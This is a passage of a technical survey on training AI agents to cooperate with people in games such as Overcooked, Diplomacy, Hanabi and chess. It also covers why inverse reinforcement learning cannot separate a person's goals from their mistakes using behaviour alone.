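| Agent keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent keeps right | 0 | 1 |

An agent that trains only with copies of itself may settle on keeping left. It then scores 1 every time in training and 0 with a person who keeps right. More training or a deeper search wouldn't help, because the agent already follows its own convention perfectly.

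Now suppose that 80% of people always keep right, 20% always keep left, and each person meets the agent ten times:

| Agent | Average score per meeting |
|---|---|
| Self-play agent that settled on left | 0.20 |
| Clone of the group, choosing a side at random each time | 0.68 |
| Best response to the clone (always keeps right) | 0.80 |
| Keeps right first, then copies the person's last choice | 0.98 |

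The clone matches its partner with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A best response, the policy that scores highest with a given partner, does better by always choosing the more common side, but it collides with the other 20% of people in all ten meetings. It could not learn to adapt by training with the clone, because the clone chooses afresh each time, so its past choices don't help predict the next one.

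### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested this problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The cooks have to cooperate in different ways across the five kitchens, such as by moving around each other in a narrow ring or passing ingredients over a counter.

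The researchers recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They split the recordings in two and trained a behavioural clone on each half. They kept one clone, the "proxy", for testing and trained an agent by reinforcement learning with the other as its partner. In most kitchens the agent first had to practise with copies of itself, because otherwise it tended to let the clone do all the work.

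Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the proxy, where they struggled even to match the clone's score. The agent trained with the clone did much better with the proxy than either the self-play agents or the clone.

Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the clone-trained agent scored higher than both the self-play agent and an agent from a small co-trained population. In the other two, it scored about the same as the better of them. Its overall lead over both was statistically significant (p = 0.01 or lower). This result excludes games in which people made no attempt to cook and mainly got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do. With those games included, the lead over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

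The failures resembled the one in the corridor. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot, so they waited there for soup while their human partner filled the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots and could lead or follow.

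People also learned to work around the self-play agents, while the proxy used in simulation could not learn during a game. This may explain why the gap was smaller with people than in simulation.

A human model can also do harm if an agent relies on it too heavily. Carroll and colleagues had a planner use the first clone to predict its partner's actions, then paired the planner with the proxy. The two often got stuck in loops and scored little or nothing for the rest of the game. The planner did well when it had an accurate model of the proxy.

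### Partners with consistent habits

A person who takes a poor route around the kitchen once will probably take it again. The ordinary Boltzmann model can't learn this from watching, because it treats each departure from the best action as a separate accident. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead:

$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

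where $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns. Good policies are likelier than bad ones, but each person is assumed to have one policy and keep to it. Every action is then evidence about which policy that is.

Their example is a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes A four days in a row. With invented numbers, suppose the model starts with a 20% chance that A is the person's usual route, 70% for B and 10% for C, and assumes that people take their usual route on 90% of days and each of the others on 5%. The model then predicts a 22% chance that the person takes A on the first day, 75% after one trip by A, and about 90% after four. A Boltzmann model that started at 22% would still predict 22% on the fifth day.

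A real game has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a network that takes 1,000 random numbers as an extra input, with each set of numbers producing a different policy. Training favours policies that score well and differ from one another. They then train a second network on games played by 50,000 of these policies to predict a player's next action from the earlier ones. The method requires no human data, but it does require knowing the reward.

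On recorded human games in three Overcooked kitchens, the method predicted actions nearly as well as a behavioural clone, while the Boltzmann model did no better than chance. Part of this gap comes from the many moments when people stand still. With those moments excluded, the Boltzmann model improved but still did worse than the other two.

Agents that trained with partners drawn from this distribution also cooperated better than agents that trained with Boltzmann partners, though they were tested with a clone rather than with people. Giving the agents a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising if the method's advantage lies in learning a partner's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest this may be because agents with memory are harder to train.

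### Sharing a side in chess

Even chess requires cooperation when two players share a side. In a tag-team game, a coin toss before each turn decides which partner moves. In hand and brain, a variant popular online, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with a piece of that type.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) uses two such formats to test strong engines with weaker programs as partners. Agents that were adapted to their partners beat an engine based on AlphaZero, even though they were weaker than it in ordinary chess. The AlphaZero-based engine does not account for a weaker partner making some of its side's decisions.

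An invented tag-team position shows why this matters. The engine can play a sharp move worth 0.80 with perfect play or a quiet one worth 0.70. After the sharp move, only one continuation keeps the advantage. The partner would find it half the time and otherwise let the value drop to 0.30. Since the partner has an even chance of making the next move, the sharp move is really worth

$$0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.30) = 0.675.$$

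The quiet move is better for this team. An engine that always made such choices would give up 0.10 whenever it played alone, so an engine can be weaker by itself but stronger with a partner. Similarly, in hand and brain, an engine has reason not to name the knight if one knight move wins but its partner is likely to choose another that loses.

The difficulty here comes from differences in skill, not from arbitrary conventions. The partners were also programs, whose weaknesses are easier to measure and train for than a stranger's.

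### Cooperation without human data

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their Overcooked results. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with one might prepare an agent for a wider range of situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because their population-trained agents also did badly with people, although that population contained only three agents.

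In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested the idea with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then froze these versions and trained a new agent to cooperate with them. The different starting points led to partners with different conventions, and including the earlier versions gave the new agent practice with less skilled partners.

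The earlier versions turned out to be essential. These are the average numbers of soups delivered with partners that the agent had not met:

| Test partner | Trained with earlier versions | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

In a study with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with self-play, population-trained or clone-trained agents (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred it to the other agents, though only narrowly to the clone-trained one (p = 0.047). It probably did better partly because the human players seldom moved. Training with unskilled partners had prepared it for this, while ordinary self-play agents rarely meet a partner who seldom moves.

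This is good evidence that people can benefit from an agent that has never seen human play. It is weaker evidence against using human data, because the clone had very little to learn from. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half the data for the training partner. They also used only one clone. They suggest that combining varied partners with humanlike ones might work better than either alone.

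A more general problem is that clones can miss some of the ways people play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) measured how cooks divided the work, using each player's share of the deliveries and of the onions put in pots. The clones reproduced only part of the range found among people. An agent trained with clones may therefore be unprepared for some human partners, and a test that uses a clone, such as Laidlaw and Dragan's, may not reveal this weakness.

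Later work has looked for better ways to vary the partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent, CoMeDi, on deliberately different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only agent tested whose teams beat the average score of people paired with a human expert (p = 0.045). The convention found by self-play worked well in only half the situations where the choice of convention mattered.

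Adapting during the game also seems to help. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 people played with an agent that models its partner's strategy. Their teams scored higher than teams whose agent was a best response to a varied population or used GAMMA, an earlier method. People also rated the adaptive agent above the population best response on trust and how smoothly the team worked.

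*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that agents trained with varied and suboptimal partners had higher scores and fewer collisions in a study with 40 people. Together with the earlier studies, this makes a fairly strong case for training with varied partners in Overcooked. It is still unclear how much a large collection of human games would add.

Overcooked has few conventions, however. Suppose a game has $K$ equally good ones, people use one of them, and each self-play agent settles on one at random. The chance that a population of 32 includes the human convention is

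$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^{32}.$$

This is almost certain with two conventions, 64% likely with 32, and 3% likely with 1,000. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that more complex games might need an unrealistically large population.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all write their orders at the same time. A player usually needs help from others to advance. One unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

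In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, entirely by self-play. They first tested it against some of the top human players in a two-player, zero-sum version of the game. DORA averaged 87% over 26 games, or 78% after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck. Its play was not perfect, since a program trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of the time. The guarantee for zero-sum games covers only perfect play, but self-play had come close enough to perfect play to beat these human players.

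With seven players, the results were very different. The researchers put one copy of a program in a game with six copies of another, so an equal share of the score would be 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that combines search with networks trained on human games:

| Single player | Six other players | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
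| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Self-play starting from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play starting from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot does badly among six copies of DORA, which would not happen if DORA were merely the weaker program. The strongest evidence comes from two DORA runs that used the same method with different random starting points. They still did poorly when they played with each other, apparently because each had learned conventions that the other did not share. The program that started from human games did far better among humanlike players, but no better among copies of DORA.

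In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that self-play drifted away from conventions that work with people even when it started from human games. They therefore applied the KL penalty for departing from human play throughout the training of their program, Diplodocus.

When Diplodocus predicts what each player might do, it picks that player's $\lambda$, the size of the penalty for departing from common human play, at random. This allows for differences in how closely people keep to such play. Diplodocus then chooses its own orders with a low $\lambda$, so it can predict humanlike moves from others without copying human weaknesses itself.

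The researchers tested two versions of the agent in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who were its opponents and allies. All players were anonymous, so the people didn't know which one was the program. Among the 48 participants who played more than two games, the two versions had the highest average scores, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating. Other programs played in some of the 200 games, so each version's result rests on fewer games than the total suggests.

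### Hanabi

In the fully cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited number of hints to tell each other what to play. Partners can develop private codes for these hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a code no person would immediately understand.

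Hu and colleagues used human games at three stages. They first combined behavioural cloning with search that stays close to human play, which gave them a better model of players at different skill levels. They then trained a best response to this model, again keeping it close to human play. During games, the agent searches again under the same restriction to handle situations it did not meet in training.

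In the first experiment, the agent outperformed human experts when each played with a varied group of unfamiliar people. In the second, experts played repeatedly with the agent and with a plain best response to a behavioural clone, and the agent did better than the best response. The second result is more informative about method because both agents learned from human play. It suggests that training a good partner takes more than practice with a clone.

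Experiments like these are expensive, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers Hanabi researchers stand-ins for people, trained on a large collection of human games. In the paper's two sets of results, the stand-ins average 22.76 and 20.86 points out of a possible 25. The benchmark also calls for methods that need little human data. The paper acknowledges that the stand-ins still need to be tested in games with people, and the Overcooked clones that missed part of the range of human play are a good reason to do so.

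## Why behaviour alone does not separate goals from mistakes

In Overcooked and Hanabi, a program knows what its human partner wants because the rules give both players the same score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer doesn't know what the person wants and faces two unknowns: the reward function $R$ and the planner $p$, the procedure that turns the person's goals into actions. Only their combined result is visible, the policy

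$$\pi = p(R).$$

In the invented position, an engine values moves A, B and C at 0.80, 0.74 and 0.30, and one player always chooses B. The player may want to win and have misjudged A. Or the player may enjoy quiet positions and be willing to give up 0.06 points to reach one, in which case B is the right choice. The record of moves is the same either way, but a coach should point out A only if the player has misjudged it.

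The choice may also depend on something missing from the record. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who give one treatment to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and another to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, an observer might conclude that the common treatment is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. An observer who trusts the doctors more than the dataset would instead conclude that some information is missing, and the data fit both conclusions equally well.

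Even if people never make mistakes, some ambiguity remains because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe this as a basic problem for both economists and machine-learning researchers in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Some of the ambiguity is harmless (doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which choices are best), but unknown mistakes cause more trouble.

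### Explanations that fit equally well

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume an observer who knows a person's full policy, meaning how the person would act in every situation they could face. This observer can predict the person perfectly and would learn nothing more by watching, but must still split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

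Without further assumptions, any reward function $R$ is compatible with the person's behaviour, because some planner produces the person's policy $\pi$ whatever $R$ is. This is a practical problem for anyone trying to act on the person's behalf. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the helper adopts, there is a reward function that fits the evidence and under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

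Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, does not exclude contrived explanations such as a planner that ignores its reward, because some of the worst explanations are also among the simplest. They construct a perfect planner whose reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, a planner that needs no reward at all, and a planner that seeks the lowest reward, paired with a reversed reward function. A sensible explanation can also be changed in this last way, by reversing both its planner and its reward.

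For the player who always chooses B, the explanations look like this:

| Explanation | Rewards for A, B, C | How the player chooses | Move to recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to win, misjudges A | 0.80, 0.74, 0.30 | Marks A down by 0.20, then takes the best move | A |
| Likes quiet positions | 0.80, 0.84, 0.30 | Takes the best move | B |
| Perfect planner | 0, 1, 0 | Takes the best move | B |
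| Reward-free planner | 0, 0, 0 | Always plays B | Any |
| Reversed planner and reward | 0, −1, 0 | Takes the worst move | A or C |
| Wants to lose, misjudges A | −0.80, −0.74, −0.30 | Reverses the signs, marks A down by 0.20, then takes the best move | C |

All six predict B every time. The recommendations include every legal move, even the blunder.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of $x$. If a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, a program can recover the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a little extra code:

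$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c_1.$$

A short program can also turn the policy into the reward-free planner $p_\pi$ with a reward of zero everywhere. Therefore

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_2 \;\le\; K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2.$$

This holds for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits, including the simplest, so the reward-free explanation is never much more complex than the simplest pair. The same argument applies to the perfect planner and its reversed version.

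A sensible explanation of behaviour has to contain more information than the behaviour itself, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where irrelevant numbers influence people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to give the size of the bias in every such case.

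They conjecture that sensible explanations are probably much more complex than the simplest ones. They can't prove this without a formal definition of "sensible", and finding one would solve much of the problem. Their evidence is that cultures differ about what counts as rational, individuals change their minds about it, and centuries of work have produced no simple recipe. This makes the conjecture plausible, though a simple recipe could still exist.

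The argument about reversed goals doesn't need the conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, so

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Reversing both a player's goal and how the player pursues it adds only two minus signs to an explanation of the player's behaviour. "Wants to win" and "wants to lose" are therefore almost equally complex explanations, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

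More observations would not help either. By Bayes' rule, the relative probability of two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ after seeing data $D$ is

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

When both hypotheses make the same predictions, the middle fraction is always 1. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that their relative probability then never changes.

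### Possible ways out

An explanation's complexity depends on the programming language used to express it. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the intended explanation, which would then be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to reasonable languages, where basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Picking a language because it favours the intended explanation would require already knowing that explanation.

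Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the reward-free planner. The perfect planner is slower, because it has to work out what the person would do once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe a shortcut for the other two constructions. Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three simple constructions, but not a mixture that uses the reward-free planner in some situations and the perfect planner in the rest.

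A more promising reply is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and her hand loses only if he holds two particular cards. She calls, which ends the hand. If she wants the money, she has presumably reasoned that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. But she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and may have taken his confidence as a sign that he does hold them. If Alice were a computer program, its code would show whether it had estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

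Inspecting an agent's code can separate goals from mistakes only if the observer knows what the variables represent, and inspecting a human brain in the same way is much harder. Examining an agent trained on human play instead would not be enough, because its internal information may differ from the person's. Jiao and colleagues found that Maia-2 usually detects a threat even when it imitates a beginner who leaves a piece to be taken.

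People routinely distinguish one another's goals from their mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about likely goals and reasonable behaviour that don't come from observation alone. For example, if we assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, chess players are unlikely to want to lose. But that assumption would not settle whether someone who plays B has misjudged A or likes quiet positions, since both are ordinary. The absurd explanations are enough to prove the theorem, but the ordinary ones are harder to rule out in practice.

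### Predicting a person perfectly

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

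The table is enough to imitate the person. Doing better than the person requires knowing which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard, which a model of their mistakes would show. More accurate prediction alone can't produce such a model, because a model that predicts perfectly leads, in Christiano's words, "exactly to human mimicry and no farther."

Christiano also doubts that describing human imperfections would be easier than describing human behaviour in full. People are not rational agents with some noise added, and it isn't clear what a perfect version of a person would do. He thinks a principled answer to what the brain optimises would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what someone hoping to help a person is looking for. He therefore allows that the question may have no well-defined answer. Armstrong and Mindermann instead assume that a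 sensible explanation exists, and argue that behaviour and simplicity are not enough to identify it.

A chess agent that had learned from human games to predict human moves perfectly would be a version of Christiano's table limited to chess. It would predict the choices in the invented position exactly, so its training loss there would be as low as possible whether the players who chose B had misjudged A or preferred quiet positions. Training on more games or using a larger network therefore couldn't show which explanation is true.

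A complete table should be more useful than this suggests, because it covers experiments that nobody has carried out. An observer could look up what the player would do after seeing the difficult follow-up to A. If the player would switch to A, the original choice looks like a mistake, and if not, it looks like a preference. In practice, this would be good evidence, but it assumes that people's choices reflect their wishes better after an explanation than before it. An explanation can also pressure or mislead someone, and the table would record the new choice without showing whether the explanation had done so. An observer can't run even this experiment on chess agents, because their training data contain moves but no explanations.

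### What a wrong model costs

Any method for inferring rewards has to assume something about the planner, and no simple assumption will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in this assumption an observer can afford. People with the true reward function $R^{*}$ act according to a planner $g$, but the observer assumes a different planner, $f$. With unlimited data, the observer arrives at a reward function $R_h$ that satisfies

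$$f(R_h) = g(R^{*}).$$

The inference succeeds in a weak sense if the same policies are best under $R_h$ and $R^{*}$. It succeeds in a stronger sense if both reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

If an observer assumes that people always choose perfectly, any departure from perfect choice can lead the observer to infer a reward function with the wrong best policies. The Boltzmann model still identifies the best policies as long as people's most likely action in each situation is the best one, whatever pattern their mistakes follow.

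The players in the invented position don't meet this condition. Suppose they all want only to win, and an observer assumes the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 10$. Solving the model for the difference in value between B and A gives

$$V(B) - V(A) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = \frac{\log 2.4}{10} \approx 0.09.$$

If the observer fixes A at its true value of 0.80, the inferred values are 0.89 for B and 0.75 for C, whose true values are 0.74 and 0.30. The observer concludes that these players want B and that C, the blunder, is almost as good as A. A different positive $\beta$ would change the sizes of the gaps between the inferred values but not their order.

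Even if players choose the best move most often, an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model can rank other policies wrongly. Suppose moves A, B and C are worth 0.80, 0.74 and 0.30, and players choose them 50%, 35% and 15% of the time. The observer correctly infers that A is best, then compares always playing B with a mixture that plays A 80% of the time and C 20%. The mixture is worth $0.8 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.70$, less than B's 0.74. But in the inferred rewards, B falls short of A by $0.36/\beta$ and the mixture by only $0.24/\beta$, so the observer prefers the mixture. Skalse and Abate prove that assuming the Boltzmann model guarantees the right ranking only if people follow that model, though the observer can be wrong about $\beta$.

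Under any of the standard models, a wrong assumption about how actions affect the world, or about how heavily people discount the future, can lead to wrong conclusions about what someone wants. For example, someone might take a treat today over one they would enjoy twice as much tomorrow because they count tomorrow's enjoyment at only 40%. An observer who assumed 90% would conclude that the person likes tomorrow's treat at most 1.11 times as much as today's. However, Skalse and Abate require the inferred reward function to have exactly the right best policies, and they expect a small error in the discount rate to do less harm than a large one.

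### When better models give better rewards

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes the reward function by a set of numbers, $\theta$, and measures the error in the inferred reward by comparing the true and inferred values of $\theta$. It measures the error in the human model by the KL divergence between people's actual policy and the policy that the model predicts for the same reward.

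The first result is that when actions can vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The squared error can exceed half its largest possible value, even if the data contain only the person's most likely actions.

The proof uses a deliberately contrived bias. In Hong and colleagues' illustration, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ determines which numbers are rewarding. If $\theta$ is almost 0, the person also strongly prefers numbers in one very narrow range, and the only recorded choice falls in that range. An observer who knows about the bias infers that $\theta$ is almost 0. If the recorded number is close to 1, an observer who doesn't know about the bias infers a high $\theta$. The two observers' models barely differ overall because the range is so narrow.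 Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, since the bias has to match the recorded actions exactly.

They also prove a reassuring result. If $\theta^{*}$ is the true set of numbers and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred set, then under certain conditions

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^{*} \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D(\text{people} \,\|\, \text{model})\big].$$

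Halving the model's average divergence from people halves the upper limit on the squared error. The main condition for this limit is strong log-concavity, and the constant $c$ measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, as a reward increases, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that this condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem.

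In experiments by Hong and colleagues, smaller errors in the model of the person consistently went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. Some experiments used simulated people moving on a grid, who were short-sighted or underestimated how often their moves would go astray. Another used recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, and the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from how they flew their spacecraft. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-perfect flying would be wrong about where they were heading. Hong and colleagues trained a behavioural clone on the recordings and blended it with a near-perfect pilot. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the clone's share increased.

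This doesn't contradict Christiano, who means by an accurate model one that predicts what people do, while Hong and colleagues mean one that predicts what people would do given a particular reward. The two explanations of B predict the same moves when each is paired with its own reward function, but they give different predictions for a player who only wanted to win. The bound applies to that difference, which an observer can't measure without knowing what the players want. In the Lunar Lander experiment, the researchers knew the goal because they had chosen the position of the pad.

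Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to other parts of the analysis. The bound assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and it isn't clear how often log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring errors by the distance between reward functions. Multiplying every reward by a million produces a distant function that ranks all policies in the same order, while two functions with tiny rewards of opposite sign are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

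Their own measure of distance is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies identically. Using it, they conclude that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the reward. This is a stronger warning than their earlier result, which didn't distinguish small errors from large ones. But it concerns what a model can guarantee, not how often real human biases cause such large errors. Hong and colleagues' experiments are encouraging about the latter, though they cover only a few simple tasks.

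### Mistakes as evidence

Mistakes can also make a person's reward easier to infer than optimal behaviour would, if the observer knows what kind of irrationality the person has. Hong and colleagues attribute this result to *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021).

How often a player makes a mistake can show how much better one move is than another, if we know the model the player follows. Suppose move A is better than move B by either 0.06 or 0.30. A perfect player would always play A, so its choices wouldn't reveal which difference is correct. A player who follows the Boltzmann model with a known $\beta$ of 10 and chooses only between A and B would play A about 65% of the time if the difference were 0.06, and about 95% if it were 0.30.

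Systematic mistakes can be informative too. Suppose an observer knows that a player undervalues every retreating move by 0.10, but the player retreats anyway. The retreat must then be at least 0.10 better than any non-retreating move. If a perfect player made the same move, the observer would learn only that it was at least as good as the alternatives.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues also compared inference using the true model of behaviour with inference that wrongly assumed the Boltzmann model. The wrong assumption made the results far worse in randomly generated decision problems and a driving environment. But in many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of irrationality with the wrong parameters still did much better than one who assumed the Boltzmann model. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming none.

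This helps researchers who can describe biases roughly but not measure them exactly. It doesn't show how to identify the kind of bias from behaviour. The player who seems to undervalue retreats might instead dislike the positions they lead to, and an observer who mistook that dislike for a bias would add 0.10 to correct an error the player never made.

### What chess escapes

Much of this difficulty disappears in chess because the rules define the reward. Rawat and Rust use chess as an example of a problem with a known reward function. If a player's only goal is the result, the planner is the only unknown. Christiano makes a similar exception for narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is good enough. He thinks this can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

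An observer who saw only the moves of chess games, and didn't know that checkmate wins, could explain them equally well by supposing that both players want to be checkmated and are very bad at it. Researchers can call a move a blunder because they already know the aim of the game. A human-trained agent can't get that knowledge from the moves alone, however many games it learns from.

Even when the reward is known, behaviour reveals only part of the planner. A planner specifies what a person would do for any reward function, but chess records only show what people do when they are trying to win at chess. They don't show how the same people would play for a draw or choose a job. Applying errors learned from chess to other decisions requires assuming that people make the same kinds of mistakes there.

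Knowing the reward in chess doesn't tell an observer how the game will continue. An observer who values a complicated position as if an engine would finish the game might conclude that weaker players like quiet positions, when they are sensibly avoiding positions they can't handle. Skalse and Abate show that an observer's errors about the consequences of actions, like this one, can spoil an inference even if the rest of the model is right.

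Players also want things that the rules don't reward, such as the time they save by resigning. An engine can show that B loses 0.06 points, but calling the move a mistake assumes that the player gained nothing in return. That assumption is fairly safe for C, which loses 0.50, because few players would give up half a point for a position they enjoy. It is much less safe for B, and small losses like this one are common in human games.

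## Methods that infer goals while allowing for mistakes

Moves alone don't show whether a player misjudges A or enjoys quiet positions, so an observer has to make an assumption. Even the Boltzmann formula is compatible with two different assumptions. Machine-learning researchers usually treat its randomness as noise in how people choose. Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, derive the same probabilities for people who always choose perfectly, by assuming that each action has an extra reward that varies from one occasion to the next and that the person knows about but the observer doesn't. Under that assumption, a player who chose the blunder C had a good reason that day. Both interpretations fit the choices equally well, but only the first allows for mistakes.

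### Assuming a known bias

People often prefer 100 dollars today to 110 dollars tomorrow, but prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models this by dividing a reward's value by $1 + kd$, where $d$ is the delay and $k$ measures impatience. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55 today, so the person takes the 100. When the same choice is 30 days away, the 100 dollars is worth 3.23 and the 110 dollars is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait.

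A naive person doesn't expect this change of mind, while a sophisticated one plans around it. In the paper's example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route to avoid the temptation.

Suppose, for illustration, that Alice sets out three steps from the shop and four from the cafe, that $k$ is 1 per step, and that the doughnut is worth 10 to her. If she is naive, she heads for the cafe only if its value $V$ satisfies $V/5 > 10/4$, so $V$ is above 12.5. At the shop door she gives in only if $V/2 < 10$, so $V$ is below 20. Her walk therefore implies that she values the cafe at between 12.5 and 20, which is more than the doughnut she ended up with.

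Evans and colleagues' program considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, impatience, randomness and beliefs about which restaurants are open. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed path and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. In one test, a character ate at the doughnut shop on two days out of three and reached the cafe by a detour on the other. The program put the probability that the character preferred the cafe at 59%. A version that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred that the character preferred doughnuts.

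The characters were fictional, and the human data are people's opinions of them. Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54% thought the character preferred the cafe, with a margin of 7 points, so the group may have been evenly split. In another experiment, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation of routes like Alice's and Beth's, but they had already seen evidence that the character liked the cafe. Without that evidence, explanations based on ignorance or ordinary preference did better. These results show that people explain behaviour in the program's terms, but not that the explanations are right. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

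Optimism is another bias that can reveal a goal. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards are worth, while an optimist takes the risk and so shows which reward is larger.

Alice abandons a good plan out of impatience, but people also start acting without a complete plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who looks ahead with a limited, random amount of effort, follows the most promising partial plan, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The random limit is similar to the hidden number of steps in a latent inference budget.

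In one puzzle, an agent collects keys to open doors and reach a gem. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without realising that it needed to fetch two other keys, and can then never reach the gem. Suppose that 60% of agents who wanted the blue gem would make this mistake, and only 2% of agents who wanted the red gem would open the same door. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent wanted the blue gem rises to 0.60/0.62, or 97%. A model that assumes perfect planning would assign the move zero probability under either goal, so the move could not be used to infer which gem the agent wanted.

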